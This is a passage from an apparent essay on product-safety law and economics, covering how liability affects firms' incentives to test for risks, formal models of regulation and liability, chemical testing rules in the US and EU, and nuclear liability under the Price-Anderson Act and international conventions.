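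The case was possible because outsiders had done the research. In 1965 the physician Irving Selikoff and his colleagues published a study of 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union around New York, and found signs of asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in almost half. Proof was also easier than for most chemicals, because asbestosis and mesothelioma can be traced to asbestos more clearly than ordinary lung cancer can. Wagner makes an exception for such diseases. Even so, the judgment came 37 years after Borel started work. Tens of thousands of others then sued, and Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Documents from later lawsuits showed that some manufacturers had known about asbestosis since the 1930s. But they lacked evidence about the people who installed the insulation, and did not try to get it.

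Tobacco is a better example of how liability can penalize a company for knowing about a danger. In 1980 Philip Morris hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble to study how nicotine affects rats. He and a colleague, Paul Mele, found that rats would press a lever to inject themselves with nicotine, a standard sign that a drug may be addictive. Philip Morris stopped DeNoble from publishing and, in 1984, closed the laboratory. In 1994 DeNoble told a congressional committee that managers had worried the findings could hurt the company in court, where a smoker named Rose Cipollone was suing it at the time.

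Scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer decades earlier, so it was too late for the company to prevent that evidence. But tobacco firms defended themselves by arguing that smokers freely chose the risk, and proof of addiction would have weakened this defence. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2006), a federal judge found that the major cigarette companies had suppressed research and destroyed documents, partly to protect themselves in lawsuits.

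These cases show that the incentive to avoid testing exists and that at least one company probably acted on it. Few firms record why they did not run a test, so the cases cannot show how much testing is prevented by liability overall.

### What the economic models assume

The economist Steven Shavell, better known for his 1984 model of regulation and liability, was more optimistic. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) found that strict liability leads firms to obtain information whenever it is worth the cost to society. The example above shows why. If victims of a dangerous product always win and the firm can always pay, $q$ is 100%, and the firm expects $10 million without the test and $17 million with it, the same as society's figures.

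Under negligence law, ignorance is a defence if the court asks only whether the firm took reasonable care given what it knew. The firm regains its incentive to test if the court also asks whether a reasonable firm would have run the test.

Wagner objects that Shavell's result assumes claimants have some other way to learn about the risk and prove their case. The objection looks right for most industrial chemicals, but it matters much less for products that injure people at once, where the accident shows what happened.

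Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, ask what happens if the law makes firms publish whatever they learn. They first assume that firms are not liable, so buyers bear any harm and will pay less for a riskier product. Compulsory disclosure helps buyers use the information firms already have, but it also makes testing less attractive, because a firm can no longer keep quiet about a bad result.

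Suppose a firm with no production costs can sell $x$ million units at a price of $10 - x$ dollars, less the harm $h$ that buyers expect from each unit. Its highest possible profit, in millions of dollars, is

$$\pi(h) = \frac{(10-h)^2}{4}.$$

The true harm is equally likely to be $2 or $6 per unit. If nobody knows which, buyers expect $4 and the firm earns $9 million. If the firm tests and must publish, it earns either $16 million or $4 million, an average of $10 million, so the test is worth $1 million to it.

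If the firm may stay silent, it publishes only a good result. If buyers still expect $4 of harm from a silent firm, the firm earns $16 million after a good result and $9 million after a bad one, an average of $12.5 million, and the test is worth $3.5 million. If buyers instead assume the worst of any silent firm, an untested product earns only $4 million, and the test is worth $6 million.

A test costing $1.2 million therefore pays under voluntary disclosure but not under compulsory disclosure. The test is also worth doing, because better-informed purchases are worth $1.5 million to society in this example. Since there are only two possible results and testing costs every firm the same, buyers can eventually infer a bad result from a firm's silence. In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, the cost varies between firms, so some silent firms don't know their results, and buyers can't distinguish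 them from firms withholding bad news. Either rule can then be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which.

Adding liability for negligence leaves their conclusions unchanged, because in the model every firm takes enough care to avoid being liable. Under strict liability, the two disclosure rules have the same effect, because buyers know they will be compensated for any harm and so news about risk does not affect what they buy. If buyers can take precautions, such as taking a drug with food, the firm gains by publishing bad news, because precautions prevent accidents it would have to pay for.

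These results rest on some demanding assumptions.

- Buyers draw correct conclusions from a firm's silence, whereas Wagner thinks that most assume an untested product is safe.
- A firm can prove that its published results are genuine, and the state can find out whether a firm is hiding any.
- Under strict liability, every victim is compensated in full, so nobody fails for lack of proof and no firm is judgment-proof.
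- The people at risk are the buyers. Workers and neighbours of a chemical plant may suffer most of the harm without affecting demand at all.

A different set-up can reverse the conclusion. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) modelled information about the value of things in general and found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to acquire it, and that sellers should have to disclose. The models are therefore a weak basis for opposing disclosure laws and a better argument for pairing them with a duty to test. Polinsky and Shavell say that compulsory disclosure would not discourage testing if the state could perfectly control what firms investigate, but regulators know too little to do this. For instance, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one.

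### Testing orders in the United States

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to make manufacturers test a chemical. To use it, the agency had to issue a formal rule for that chemical, finding that existing data were inadequate and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or would reach people or the environment in substantial amounts. The EPA therefore often needed evidence of risk or exposure before it could require tests. By 1989, according to figures that Wagner cites, manufacturers had supplied full results for only six chemicals, and the agency had not finished assessing any of them. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when it began its reviews in 1979.

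Makers of new chemicals had to notify the EPA before production and hand over any safety data they had, but the Act did not require a minimum amount of data. Congressional researchers found in 1983 that only about 17% of these notices contained any information on long-term effects. A maker that reported a worrying result could expect a demand for further tests, while one that had run no tests would probably face no further demands. The disclosure rule thus discouraged testing, much as Polinsky and Shavell later modelled. *Beyond Tort* cites a 2001 estimate that scientists had studied only 3,500 of the 60,000 to 70,000 chemicals in North American use well enough to assess their risk to human health.

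Publicity achieved more than the EPA's formal powers had. In 1997 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, reported that it could not find basic toxicity results for most of the chemicals American industry used in the largest quantities. The next year the EPA, the Fund and the industry's trade association agreed on a voluntary programme for about 2,800 such chemicals. Companies eventually sponsored more than 2,200 of them, gathering existing data or running new tests.

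Congress rewrote the Act in 2016. The EPA can now order tests directly, without a formal rule or a prior finding of risk, if it needs the data to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one. It must also decide on the safety of each new chemical before production begins, though the law still sets no minimum package of tests. The EPA has used its new power to order tests, including for PFAS, a large family of very persistent chemicals. But in 2024 a federal appeals court struck down an order to test a solvent on birds, because the agency had not adequately shown that it needed the study. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the EPA had usually missed the 90-day deadline for reviewing new chemicals.

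### "No data, no market" in Europe

The European Union put the burden on industry with REACH, a regulation that took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data. The requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Article 5, headed "No data, no market", bans the sale of a substance that should be registered but is not. Under this rule, the untested product in the earlier example would earn nothing, so the firm would compare $17 million with zero and run the test. REACH also makes companies that register the same substance share data and costs, so that competitors don't benefit from the research for free.

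Companies had registered more than 20,000 substances with the European Chemicals Agency by the final deadline for existing chemicals in 2018. This is far more than American testing orders ever covered, but the quality of the files is uneven. The agency examined 286 files in detail in 2018 and found important safety information missing from 211. It had picked many of them because it suspected gaps, so the proportion among all files was probably lower. Many companies also avoid new experiments by arguing that their substance will behave like a similar one already tested. This saves money and spares animals, but it is reliable only if the two substances are alike in the ways that affect safety.

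Registration is weaker than premarket approval. The agency checks that the file is complete before the company can sell the substance, but does not have to agree that the substance is safe. If the agency later finds the data inadequate, the company can usually keep selling the substance while it produces more data.

### Making untested firms prove their innocence

Wagner and Berger wanted courts to change the incentive. Berger proposed that claimants no longer have to prove causation, and that companies be held liable for failing to develop and share important information about risk. Wagner proposed that courts presume causation if a manufacturer had skipped basic tests, unless the manufacturer could prove otherwise. If this presumption raised victims' chance of winning from 20% to 50% in the example, the firm would expect to earn $15 million from an untested product, so it would choose to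 test.

The drawback is that some firms would pay for illnesses they had not caused. *Getting to Causation in Toxic Tort Cases* defends the courts' ordinary standard against such proposals and criticises claimants' attempts to get round it. Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, shows why the standard matters. Hundreds of families blamed it for birth defects, and its maker withdrew it in 1983 because of the cost of the lawsuits, but extensive research found no good evidence that the drug was responsible. Bendectin's maker would probably have escaped Wagner's presumption because it had plenty of studies, but the maker of an equally harmless, untested product would not have.

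American courts have not adopted either proposal as a general rule, so nobody knows how well they would work. The new European directive's presumption against defendants who withhold evidence does not apply to a firm that never ran the test.

A court could also make the defendant pay for the missing research. The law professor Alexandra Lahav calls this a "knowledge remedy". *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2022) builds on her idea and proposes liability rules that make companies investigate what they have chosen not to know. Something similar happened in West Virginia and Ohio, where a DuPont plant had contaminated drinking water with PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. Under a settlement that a court approved in 2005, DuPont paid for a panel of three independent epidemiologists. The project collected health data from about 69,000 people, and by 2012 the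 panel had found probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont had agreed not to dispute that PFOA could cause any disease the panel linked to it, and residents gave up claims over the others. In 2017 DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours agreed to pay about $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims.

In this case a lawsuit produced better evidence than the regulators had, and both sides had agreed in advance to accept the findings. But the lawsuit began only because the residents' lawyer had obtained DuPont's internal files, which contained years of company research on PFOA. A company that had never done such research would have been harder to bring to that settlement.

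### An international agreement about tests

A chemical company that sells in thirty countries wants to avoid repeating the same rat study for each one. In 1981 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a decision on the mutual acceptance of data. The decision binds the members, although it is not a treaty. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical by the OECD's methods and quality rules, the other members must accept the data when they assess that chemical.

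The arrangement has three parts.

1. OECD test guidelines set out the method, such as which animals to use, how many, at what doses and for how long.
2. Rules of good laboratory practice require a written study plan, a responsible study director, independent quality checks and an archive of the raw data. American regulators had introduced such rules in 1978, after discovering that a large commercial laboratory, Industrial Bio-Test, had fabricated results.
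3. Each government inspects its own laboratories and audits some of their studies. A decision of 1989 set common rules for these inspections, so that other governments would have grounds to trust them.

Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997, and India, Brazil and South Africa are among those that have. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and industry about €309 million a year by avoiding duplicate tests and other work. It also spares many animals from testing.

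Governments agreed to this partly because it requires so little of them. The OECD decision obliges countries only to accept each other's test data, so a country can still ban a chemical that its neighbour allows, even if both relied on the same study. The Chicago Convention goes further and requires countries to recognise each other's certificates that an aircraft is fit to fly. The OECD decision also creates no duty to test anything, so that duty has to come from national law or from rules like REACH.

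Test data have supported stricter agreements too. The Stockholm Convention of 2001, which restricts or bans some of the most persistent pollutants, screens new candidates against measurable criteria. A chemical can count as persistent, for example, if half of it remains in water after two months. Governments have used this process to add many substances to the original twelve, including PFOA in 2019.

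Countries can fail to agree even when the evidence is good, though. The Rotterdam Convention requires exporters of listed hazardous chemicals to obtain the importing country's consent. Its scientific committee has recommended listing chrysotile, the most widely used form of asbestos. Scientists do not seriously doubt the danger, and listing would not ban the trade. But the decision requires consensus, and a handful of countries have repeatedly blocked it since 2006.

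## The economic case for using both regulation and liability, from 1984

By the 1980s American law regulated drugs, aircraft and toxic waste, and also let people sue when these caused harm. Economists found this hard to justify, because if a safety standard already makes firms take the right amount of care, lawsuits seem to add legal fees and little benefit. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) observed in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that economists had generally treated rules and lawsuits as substitutes, and advised governments to choose whichever was cheaper to run.

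In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argued that the choice depends on four things.

- **Who knows more about the risk.** A homeowner knows better than any agency whether a tree in her garden might fall on the neighbour's garage. Liability leaves the decision to her. An agency may know more about a risk that only epidemiologists can assess.
- **Whether the injurer can pay.** A firm that could cause $1 billion of harm but owns $10 million has little to fear from the other $990 million.
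- **Whether anyone would sue.** Victims may not know what made them ill, or each may have lost too little to bother.
- **Administrative cost.** A regulator has to check firms whether or not they hurt anyone, while a court gets involved only after harm.

Liability works better when private parties understand the risks better than regulators do, and it costs less to administer. The case for regulation is stronger when those who cause harm could not pay for it or might never be sued. Shavell thought that societies had roughly followed this logic, leaving everyday accidents to the courts and regulating hazards such as explosives and carcinogens, though he conceded that interest groups also shape the law. His claim is hard to test, because almost any mixture of liability and regulation can be rationalised afterwards using some of the four factors. But the factors fit the earlier cases fairly well,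 since many steamboat owners could not pay and many Vioxx patients could not prove what had caused their heart attacks.

### A model with two kinds of firm

Shavell's mathematical version, which Shavell (1983) first circulated as *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows why using both tools can beat using either. A firm spends $x$ on care, which lowers the probability $p(x)$ of an accident that would do harm $h$. Society wants to minimise the total cost of care and accidents,

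$$x + p(x)\,h.$$

Each firm knows its own $h$. The regulator knows only how $h$ varies across firms, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Under strict liability, a firm pays only if somebody sues, which happens with probability $q$, and it can never pay more than its assets $y$. It therefore minimises

$$x + p(x)\,q\,\min(h, y).$$

A simple example has the same structure. Let the accident probability be $1/(1+x)$, and measure everything in millions of dollars. Half the firms would cause harm of 16 and half would cause harm of 64. The ideal level of care is the point where spending one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm:

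$$\frac{h}{(1+x)^2} = 1, \qquad x = \sqrt{h} - 1.$$

This gives 3 for the low-harm firms and 7 for the high-harm firms. The social costs are 3 + 16/4 = 7 and 7 + 64/8 = 15, an average of 11.

Now suppose the law relies on liability alone, firms can pay for the harm, and the chance of a lawsuit is 9/16. Firms then act as if the harm were 9 or 36 and choose care levels of 2 or 5. If the law relies on regulation alone, the best single standard is the care level for the average harm of 40, which is $\sqrt{40} - 1$, or about 5.3. Low-harm firms then take too much care and high-harm firms too little.

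With both tools, the regulator can lower the standard to 3. This brings the low-harm firms up to their ideal level, and the threat of lawsuits still makes the high-harm firms spend 5.

| Arrangement | Care, low-harm firms | Care, high-harm firms | Average social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Liability alone | 2 | 5 | 11.5 |
| One standard alone | 5.3 | 5.3 | 11.65 |
| Standard of 3 plus liability | 3 | 5 | 11.33 |

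Using both regulation and liability is not always better than using one alone. If the chance of a lawsuit falls below about 45%, liability is too weak to be worth relying on, and the regulator does best to set the standard at 5.3 for everyone. If victims always sue and firms can always pay, liability alone achieves the ideal outcome, and adding a standard does not improve it.

In Shavell's example, the harm a firm might cause ranged from $10,000 to $100,000. Without liability, the best regulatory standard required $86.12 of care. When firms had assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard alongside liability fell to $70, and it affected only firms that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, the best standard was again $86.12, and liability made no difference.

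A regulatory standard may therefore look too low for the more dangerous firms and still be the right one, provided that the threat of liability makes those firms do more. If courts treated compliance as proof of adequate care, firms that met the standard would no longer face that threat, and there would be no reason to set the standard so low.

### What a test adds

In this model, the regulator cannot distinguish a firm that would cause harm of 16 from one that would cause harm of 64. If a test could tell them apart, the regulator could require care of 3 from the first and 7 from the second, and the average cost would fall to 11. The test is worth up to 0.33 per firm if the law already combines a standard with liability, and up to 0.65 if it relies on the standard alone. It is worth running only if it costs less than that, including the cost of enforcing two standards instead of one.

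A test could reach the same result through the courts. If the record of the test made every victim's claim succeed, $q$ would rise to 1 and liability alone would bring the cost down to 11. This is the simplest form of the evidence claim. In the model, good liability rules also make tests less valuable to a regulator, because liability already achieves part of the cost reduction.

A high-harm firm would prefer that the test not identify it as one. With liability and the standard of 3, such a firm spends 5 on care and expects to pay 6 in damages, a total of 11. If the regulator learns that the firm is high-harm and requires it to spend 7 on care, the firm expects to pay 4.5 in damages and its total rises to 11.5. It would therefore spend up to 0.5 to pass as a low-harm firm. Boeing classified a failure of MCAS as "major" rather than catastrophic, which shows how much can depend on the category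 that a manufacturer's own analysis supports.

Shavell also considered a regulator who knows something about the risk that firms do not. If a hazard is worse than firms believe, they take too little care even when they expect every victim to sue, and a standard can correct this. In his example, the best standard to use alongside liability rose from $70 to $81 when the harm was $10,000 greater than firms expected. When the harm was $10,000 less than expected, the best standard was zero, because firms were already taking more than enough care.

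He assumed that the regulator could not tell firms everything it knew, because some information is too technical to pass on. Publishing clear test results would weaken that assumption and let firms facing liability act on accurate figures. However, the model takes each side's knowledge as given, so it leaves out why a firm might choose not to investigate a chemical.

### When firms cannot predict the court

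Shavell's case for using both regulation and liability depends on some injurers not paying for all the harm they cause. Kolstad and colleagues found a reason in negligence law that would hold even if every victim sued and every firm could pay. A firm pays for the whole accident if a court finds it negligent and nothing otherwise, but it often can't know beforehand how much care the court will require.

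Take a firm that could cause harm of 16, so that its ideal care is 3. If it knows that the court will demand exactly 3, it spends 3 and is never liable. Suppose instead that the court is equally likely to demand 2 or 4. If the firm spends 2, it has a one in three chance of an accident and, after an accident, an even chance of losing in court. Its expected cost is

$$2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{16}{3} \approx 4.67.$$

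Spending 4 removes the liability altogether and costs less, so the firm takes more care than it should. Now suppose the court is equally likely to require 1 or 5. The firm could spend 5 to rule out liability, but it does slightly better by spending about 1.8 and accepting the risk, for an expected cost of 4.66. The firm therefore takes too much care under modest uncertainty and too little under greater uncertainty, even though the court is right on average in both cases. Kolstad and his co-authors prove this more generally and suggest that the greater uncertainty is typical of new technologies, with genetic engineering as their example.

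A minimum standard helps when firms are careless. The model assumes that courts never demand less care than the regulator does, so a minimum rules out the most lenient verdicts, and firms respond by taking more care than the minimum requires. The regulator should therefore set the minimum below the ideal level of care. If firms are already too careful, the regulator should not set one.

A poorly chosen minimum can make things worse. In the example, a minimum of 2 would rule out the lenient verdict and push the firm to 5, which costs society slightly more than setting no minimum. Kolstad and his colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a smooth range of possible verdicts and a regulator that knows the ideal level. An agreed test method might be a more practical remedy, since it would give firms and courts a shared idea of reasonable care.

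### Schmitz's objection

Schmitz (2000) thought in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that neither argument had succeeded. If the regulator in the Kolstad model knows the ideal level of care, it can require that level, and liability is unnecessary.

Schmitz replies to Shavell that if only nine victims in sixteen sue, a court can multiply each award by 16/9. The firm's expected payment then equals the harm it does, and it takes the ideal amount of care. He proves that if courts set damages this way and all firms are equally wealthy, adding a standard to liability never helps.

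In the example, the multiplied damages would be about 28 for a low-harm firm and 114 for a high-harm firm. Suppose each firm owns only 64. Low-harm firms can pay in full, so they choose the ideal care level of 3. High-harm firms can pay at most 64 and expect to do so in nine of every sixteen accidents, so they choose a care level of 5. The average cost is 11.33, the same as under joint use earlier, but without any regulation. Adding a standard of 3 or less would change nothing. A standard between 3 and 5 would only make low-harm firms spend too much on care, and one above 5 would bind all firms, so liability would have no effect.

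The result changes if wealth varies. Suppose half the firms of each kind own nothing, the other half can pay any award, and victims always sue. Liability alone costs an average of 25.5, because the penniless firms take no care. A single standard alone costs 11.65, as before. Using both, with a standard of about 4.7, costs 11.49. The standard makes the penniless firms take some care, and liability makes the wealthy high-harm firms take their ideal care of 7. The best standard is again lower than it would be without liability, which agrees with Shavell and with Kolstad and his colleagues.

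Variation in wealth seems the most convincing reason for joint use, since almost every industry contains both large firms and precarious ones. Multiplied damages are much less realistic, because courts would need to know how many victims never sue, and American juries usually award punitive damages to punish outrageous conduct, not to make up for victims who don't sue. Schmitz points out that the state could instead apply the standard only to poor firms and leave rich ones to the courts. That would cost 11.32 in the example, less than joint use, but it might violate equal treatment under the law.

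### When compliance should end liability

These models all concern how to make firms more careful. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) considers how lawsuits can stop useful firms from operating at all. In its model, some firms are safe and others need extra precautions, and courts sometimes confuse the two. Suppose a safe power plant has a 5% chance of an accident, and after an accident a court would wrongly hold it liable for $100 million one time in four. The plant's expected liability is $1.25 million, even though it has done nothing wrong. If the owner expected only a small profit, this may be enough to stop construction.

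That matters to society only if the plant's benefits to others exceed what its owner earns. If firms captured the full value of what they do, or if courts rarely made mistakes, courts alone would work as well as any combination of courts and regulation. Otherwise, a regulator can help by deciding in advance which designs are safe and limiting the damages their owners might face.

How far approval should limit damages depends on what happens when the regulator is wrong. Suppose an unsafe plant without extra precautions does $20 million of harm on average. If a plant is worth $30 million to society, even the unsafe ones the regulator approves by mistake are worth having, and approval should end liability. If a plant is worth $15 million, approval should reduce damages without ending them. Small damages would deter some unsafe plants while hardly affecting safe ones, which have fewer accidents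 and lose fewer cases.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that complete immunity should be quite rare. They think it might suit vaccines and treatments for the terminally ill, but not aircraft maintenance. They find that regulation alone does no better than courts alone if regulators and courts make the same mistakes. A regulator announces its verdict before firms decide whether to take precautions, so an unsafe firm that was wrongly approved knows it can skip them. The case for relying on regulators instead of courts therefore depends on regulators being better at telling safe firms from unsafe ones, which usually means having better tests.

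The theory assumes that the government cannot subsidise firms. If subsidies are possible, the government could pay firms directly for the wider benefits and leave liability in place. The immunity rule also depends on an estimate of an activity's total value to society, which an industry asking for immunity will have an incentive to overstate.

### Firms that cannot pay

Schwartzstein and Shleifer set aside the judgment-proof problem, but it may be the strongest reason not to rely on lawsuits for very large risks. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analysed it with a similar model. In the running example, a firm that owns 16 and could cause 64 of harm behaves as if it could cause only 16, even if victims always sue. It spends 3 on precautions instead of 7, which raises the social cost from 15 to 19.

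One remedy is to make such firms buy insurance. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that this makes firms more careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are, and less careful if it cannot. Suppose the firm must insure for the full 64. An insurer that can measure its care will charge $64/(1+x)$, so the firm bears the whole expected harm through its premium and spends 7 on care. An insurer that cannot measure care charges the same premium whatever the firm does, so the firm spends nothing on care. In this model an accident is then certain, and the social cost is 64. Victims are compensated in both cases. The model exaggerates the size of the loss, but it shows how compulsory insurance can be worse than none.

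Whether compulsory insurance improves safety therefore depends largely on inspection. An early example is the British boiler insurers who sold small policies and sometimes skipped the inspection. Shavell also considered requiring firms to own a minimum amount of assets. This keeps out firms with too little to lose, but also some poor firms whose business is worth the risk. Insolvency has come up again in the dispute over AI liability, but the law has dealt with it most thoroughly in nuclear power.

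### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

A serious reactor accident could bankrupt any utility, and it might cause cancers decades later that nobody could trace to it. On Shavell's reasoning, such a risk calls for heavy regulation. The United States requires every commercial reactor to have a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which reviews the safety case before the reactor runs and keeps inspectors at every operating plant. Congress also wanted a source of money for victims.

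A 1957 government study estimated that the worst reactor accident would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million. The Price-Anderson Act of that year required owners of large reactors to buy this insurance, added up to $500 million of public money, and capped liability at the total of $560 million, which was 8% of the estimated property damage.

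Congress later replaced most of the public money with contributions from the industry. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), victims of an accident at a large reactor would now receive money in this order.

1. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million. In 2025 this cover cost about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor.
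2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme then share the remaining cost equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total.
3. A surcharge of up to 5% on those contributions brings the limit to about $16.3 billion.
4. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide more. The Act does not specify where the money would come from.

Owners never have to contribute more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so full payment could take more than six years. In exchange for the cap, a reactor's owner accepts all liability to the public. After a severe release of radiation, the owner also gives up most legal defences, which makes its liability in effect strict.

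The scheme's largest use followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in all, including legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. No American nuclear accident has cost more than the first layer of insurance covers, so nobody knows how well the second layer would work.

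The scheme is better at compensating victims than at deterring carelessness. After a catastrophe, the owner of the damaged reactor would contribute the same $158 million per reactor as every other owner. It would also lose the reactor, which is a strong incentive to avoid accidents, but that loss is the same however many people live downwind. Sharing the bill gives each owner a reason to worry about how the others run their plants, but safety still depends mainly on the licence.

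In July 2026 the NRC proposed longer licence renewals, more flexible rules on where reactors can go, and safety requirements focused on credible, significant risks. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) called this possibly the commission's most consequential licensing reform in a generation. Dropping rules that prevent few accidents would be sensible on any theory. But Shavell's argument for a lower standard works only if liability makes the more dangerous firms exceed it, and the Price-Anderson cap limits how far liability can do that.

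The law treats contractors who run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites differently. The department pays for all their liability to the public, up to $16.6 billion per accident, so lawsuits cost them nothing. Instead, it can fine them for breaking safety rules, and individuals who break the rules knowingly and wilfully can face criminal charges. The Department of Energy (2023) told Congress that this arrangement supports safety and that no adequate alternative exists. The department is not a neutral judge, since it is the main beneficiary, but replacing lost liability with penalties is at least consistent with the theory.

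### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which released radiation from three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. If three American reactors at one site had the same accident, the cap would be $47.8 billion, and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest.

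The service does not estimate the subsidy's value, which depends heavily on the chance of a disaster. Suppose an accident at one reactor does $90 billion of damage, of which the scheme pays $16.3 billion. If the chance of such an accident is one in a million per reactor each year, the uncovered loss averages about $74,000 a year per reactor. If the chance is one in 10,000, the average is $7.4 million. The higher chance is plausible, since the world has had two very large accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 years of reactor operation, though American reactors may well be safer than that record suggests. For a large reactor, $7.4 million a year is a little under a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. That is much more than the price of the reactor's first layer of insurance, but probably not enough to decide whether nuclear power is viable. Assuming a worse accident than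 Fukushima would raise the figure.

Supporters reply that the law guarantees victims a fund, pays them faster than ordinary lawsuits would, and costs taxpayers little. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, adds in its statement *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech* that investors need certainty about liability before they build. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, finding that the fund, together with Congress's commitment to act if the money ran out, was a reasonable substitute for an ordinary right to sue.

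The best argument for the cap is that a company without one would not pay unlimited damages either. Japanese law sets no limit on a reactor operator's liability. In 2008 Tepco, which ran the Fukushima plant, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, far above its defences, but it had not strengthened them when the wave came three years later. It then needed government money to compensate the victims. Unlimited liability neither prevented the accident nor ensured that the company could pay for it. A pool of 95 reactors gives American victims more than most bankrupt utilities could.

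That justifies the pool better than the cap. Congress could keep the pool and still make the owner at fault pay further damages until its assets ran out. The subsidy is more obvious for small reactors. Those below 100 megawatts need no more than $74 million of insurance and do not contribute to the pool. The government covers any further damage up to a limit of $560 million, which has not changed since 1957.

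### The nuclear liability conventions

Radiation crosses borders, so governments began negotiating liability early. The Paris Convention of 1960 covers mainly western European countries, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to all countries. Both make the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable for an accident and protect its suppliers from claims. They require the operator to carry insurance, let countries limit its liability, and generally send all claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. A revision of the Paris Convention that took effect in 2022 raised the operator's minimum liability to €700 million.

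These agreements are evidence against a general claim of displacement. Governments had a treaty on nuclear liability more than thirty years before they adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. The safety treaty is also fairly mild. It requires each country to have an independent regulator and to submit reports on its plants for the other members to review, but it has no international inspectors or penalties.

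The liability conventions have large gaps, however. The Soviet Union had joined neither when Chernobyl's fallout reached its neighbours in 1986, and it paid them nothing. The United States stayed out of both because its own law lets victims sue suppliers, with the operator's coverage paying the claims. It instead joined a third agreement, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which took effect in April 2015. Members must have a national compensation scheme and contribute additional money after a serious accident. The NRC estimates that, for an accident in the United States, these contributions would add at most about $57 million to the $16.3 billion from the domestic scheme. American suppliers are supposed to fund the country's contributions for accidents elsewhere, but in early 2025 the Department of Energy was still working out how to divide the cost.

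These rules have not settled every worry about liability, even between two members. Japan agreed in March 2026 to help finance small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, a $40 billion project. According to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which reproduced a *Financial Times* report, the deal stalled because Japanese lenders feared having to pay for an American meltdown. Price-Anderson covers anyone legally liable for an accident, so their exposure ought to be small. The US commerce department assured them that they would have no liability, but it had not put the promise in writing by late July.

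## What a passed test is worth in court

Shavell's case for a modest safety standard assumes that victims can still sue a firm that meets it. In the United States they usually can, because the law treats breaking a safety rule very differently from obeying one.

If a firm breaks a rule, a doctrine called negligence per se generally lets the court treat the violation as a breach of the firm's duty of care. The rule must be meant to prevent the kind of accident that occurred and to protect people like the claimant, who still has to prove that the violation caused her injury. In a product liability case, a product that violates a relevant safety rule is likewise defective. If the firm obeyed the rule, the jury may count that in its favour but can still find the firm negligent or its product defective. The compliance defence, which argues that obeying the rule should defeat or weaken a claim,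 rarely ends a case by itself.

The asymmetry makes sense for rules that set a minimum. A firm that falls below it has plainly done too little, but one that meets it may still have left out a cheap precaution its product needed. Regulators also write most rules before they have seen the product.

Compliance is a stronger defence when the regulator has weighed competing concerns instead of setting a minimum. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a mother who read only Spanish gave aspirin to her baby. The label warned in English about Reye's syndrome, a rare disease that left him severely disabled. The FDA required the warning in English and allowed, but did not require, other languages. California's highest court held that the maker did not have to do more, because legislators and agencies were better placed to decide which languages a label should carry. Some legislatures have also strengthened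 the defence. Texas law presumes that a maker is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal standard for the risk in question, but the claimant can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate.

### Medical devices: light and full review

Pre-emption is a much stronger defence than compliance because a judge can dismiss a pre-empted claim before trial, sometimes before the claimant has seen any of the maker's files. Congress may write a pre-emption clause into a statute. Courts may also infer pre-emption when a firm could not obey both federal and state law, when state law would obstruct a federal purpose, or when federal rules leave no room for state law in that field.

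The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing requirements for a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Supreme Court has interpreted this clause twice, ruling for the patients in one case and against them in the other.

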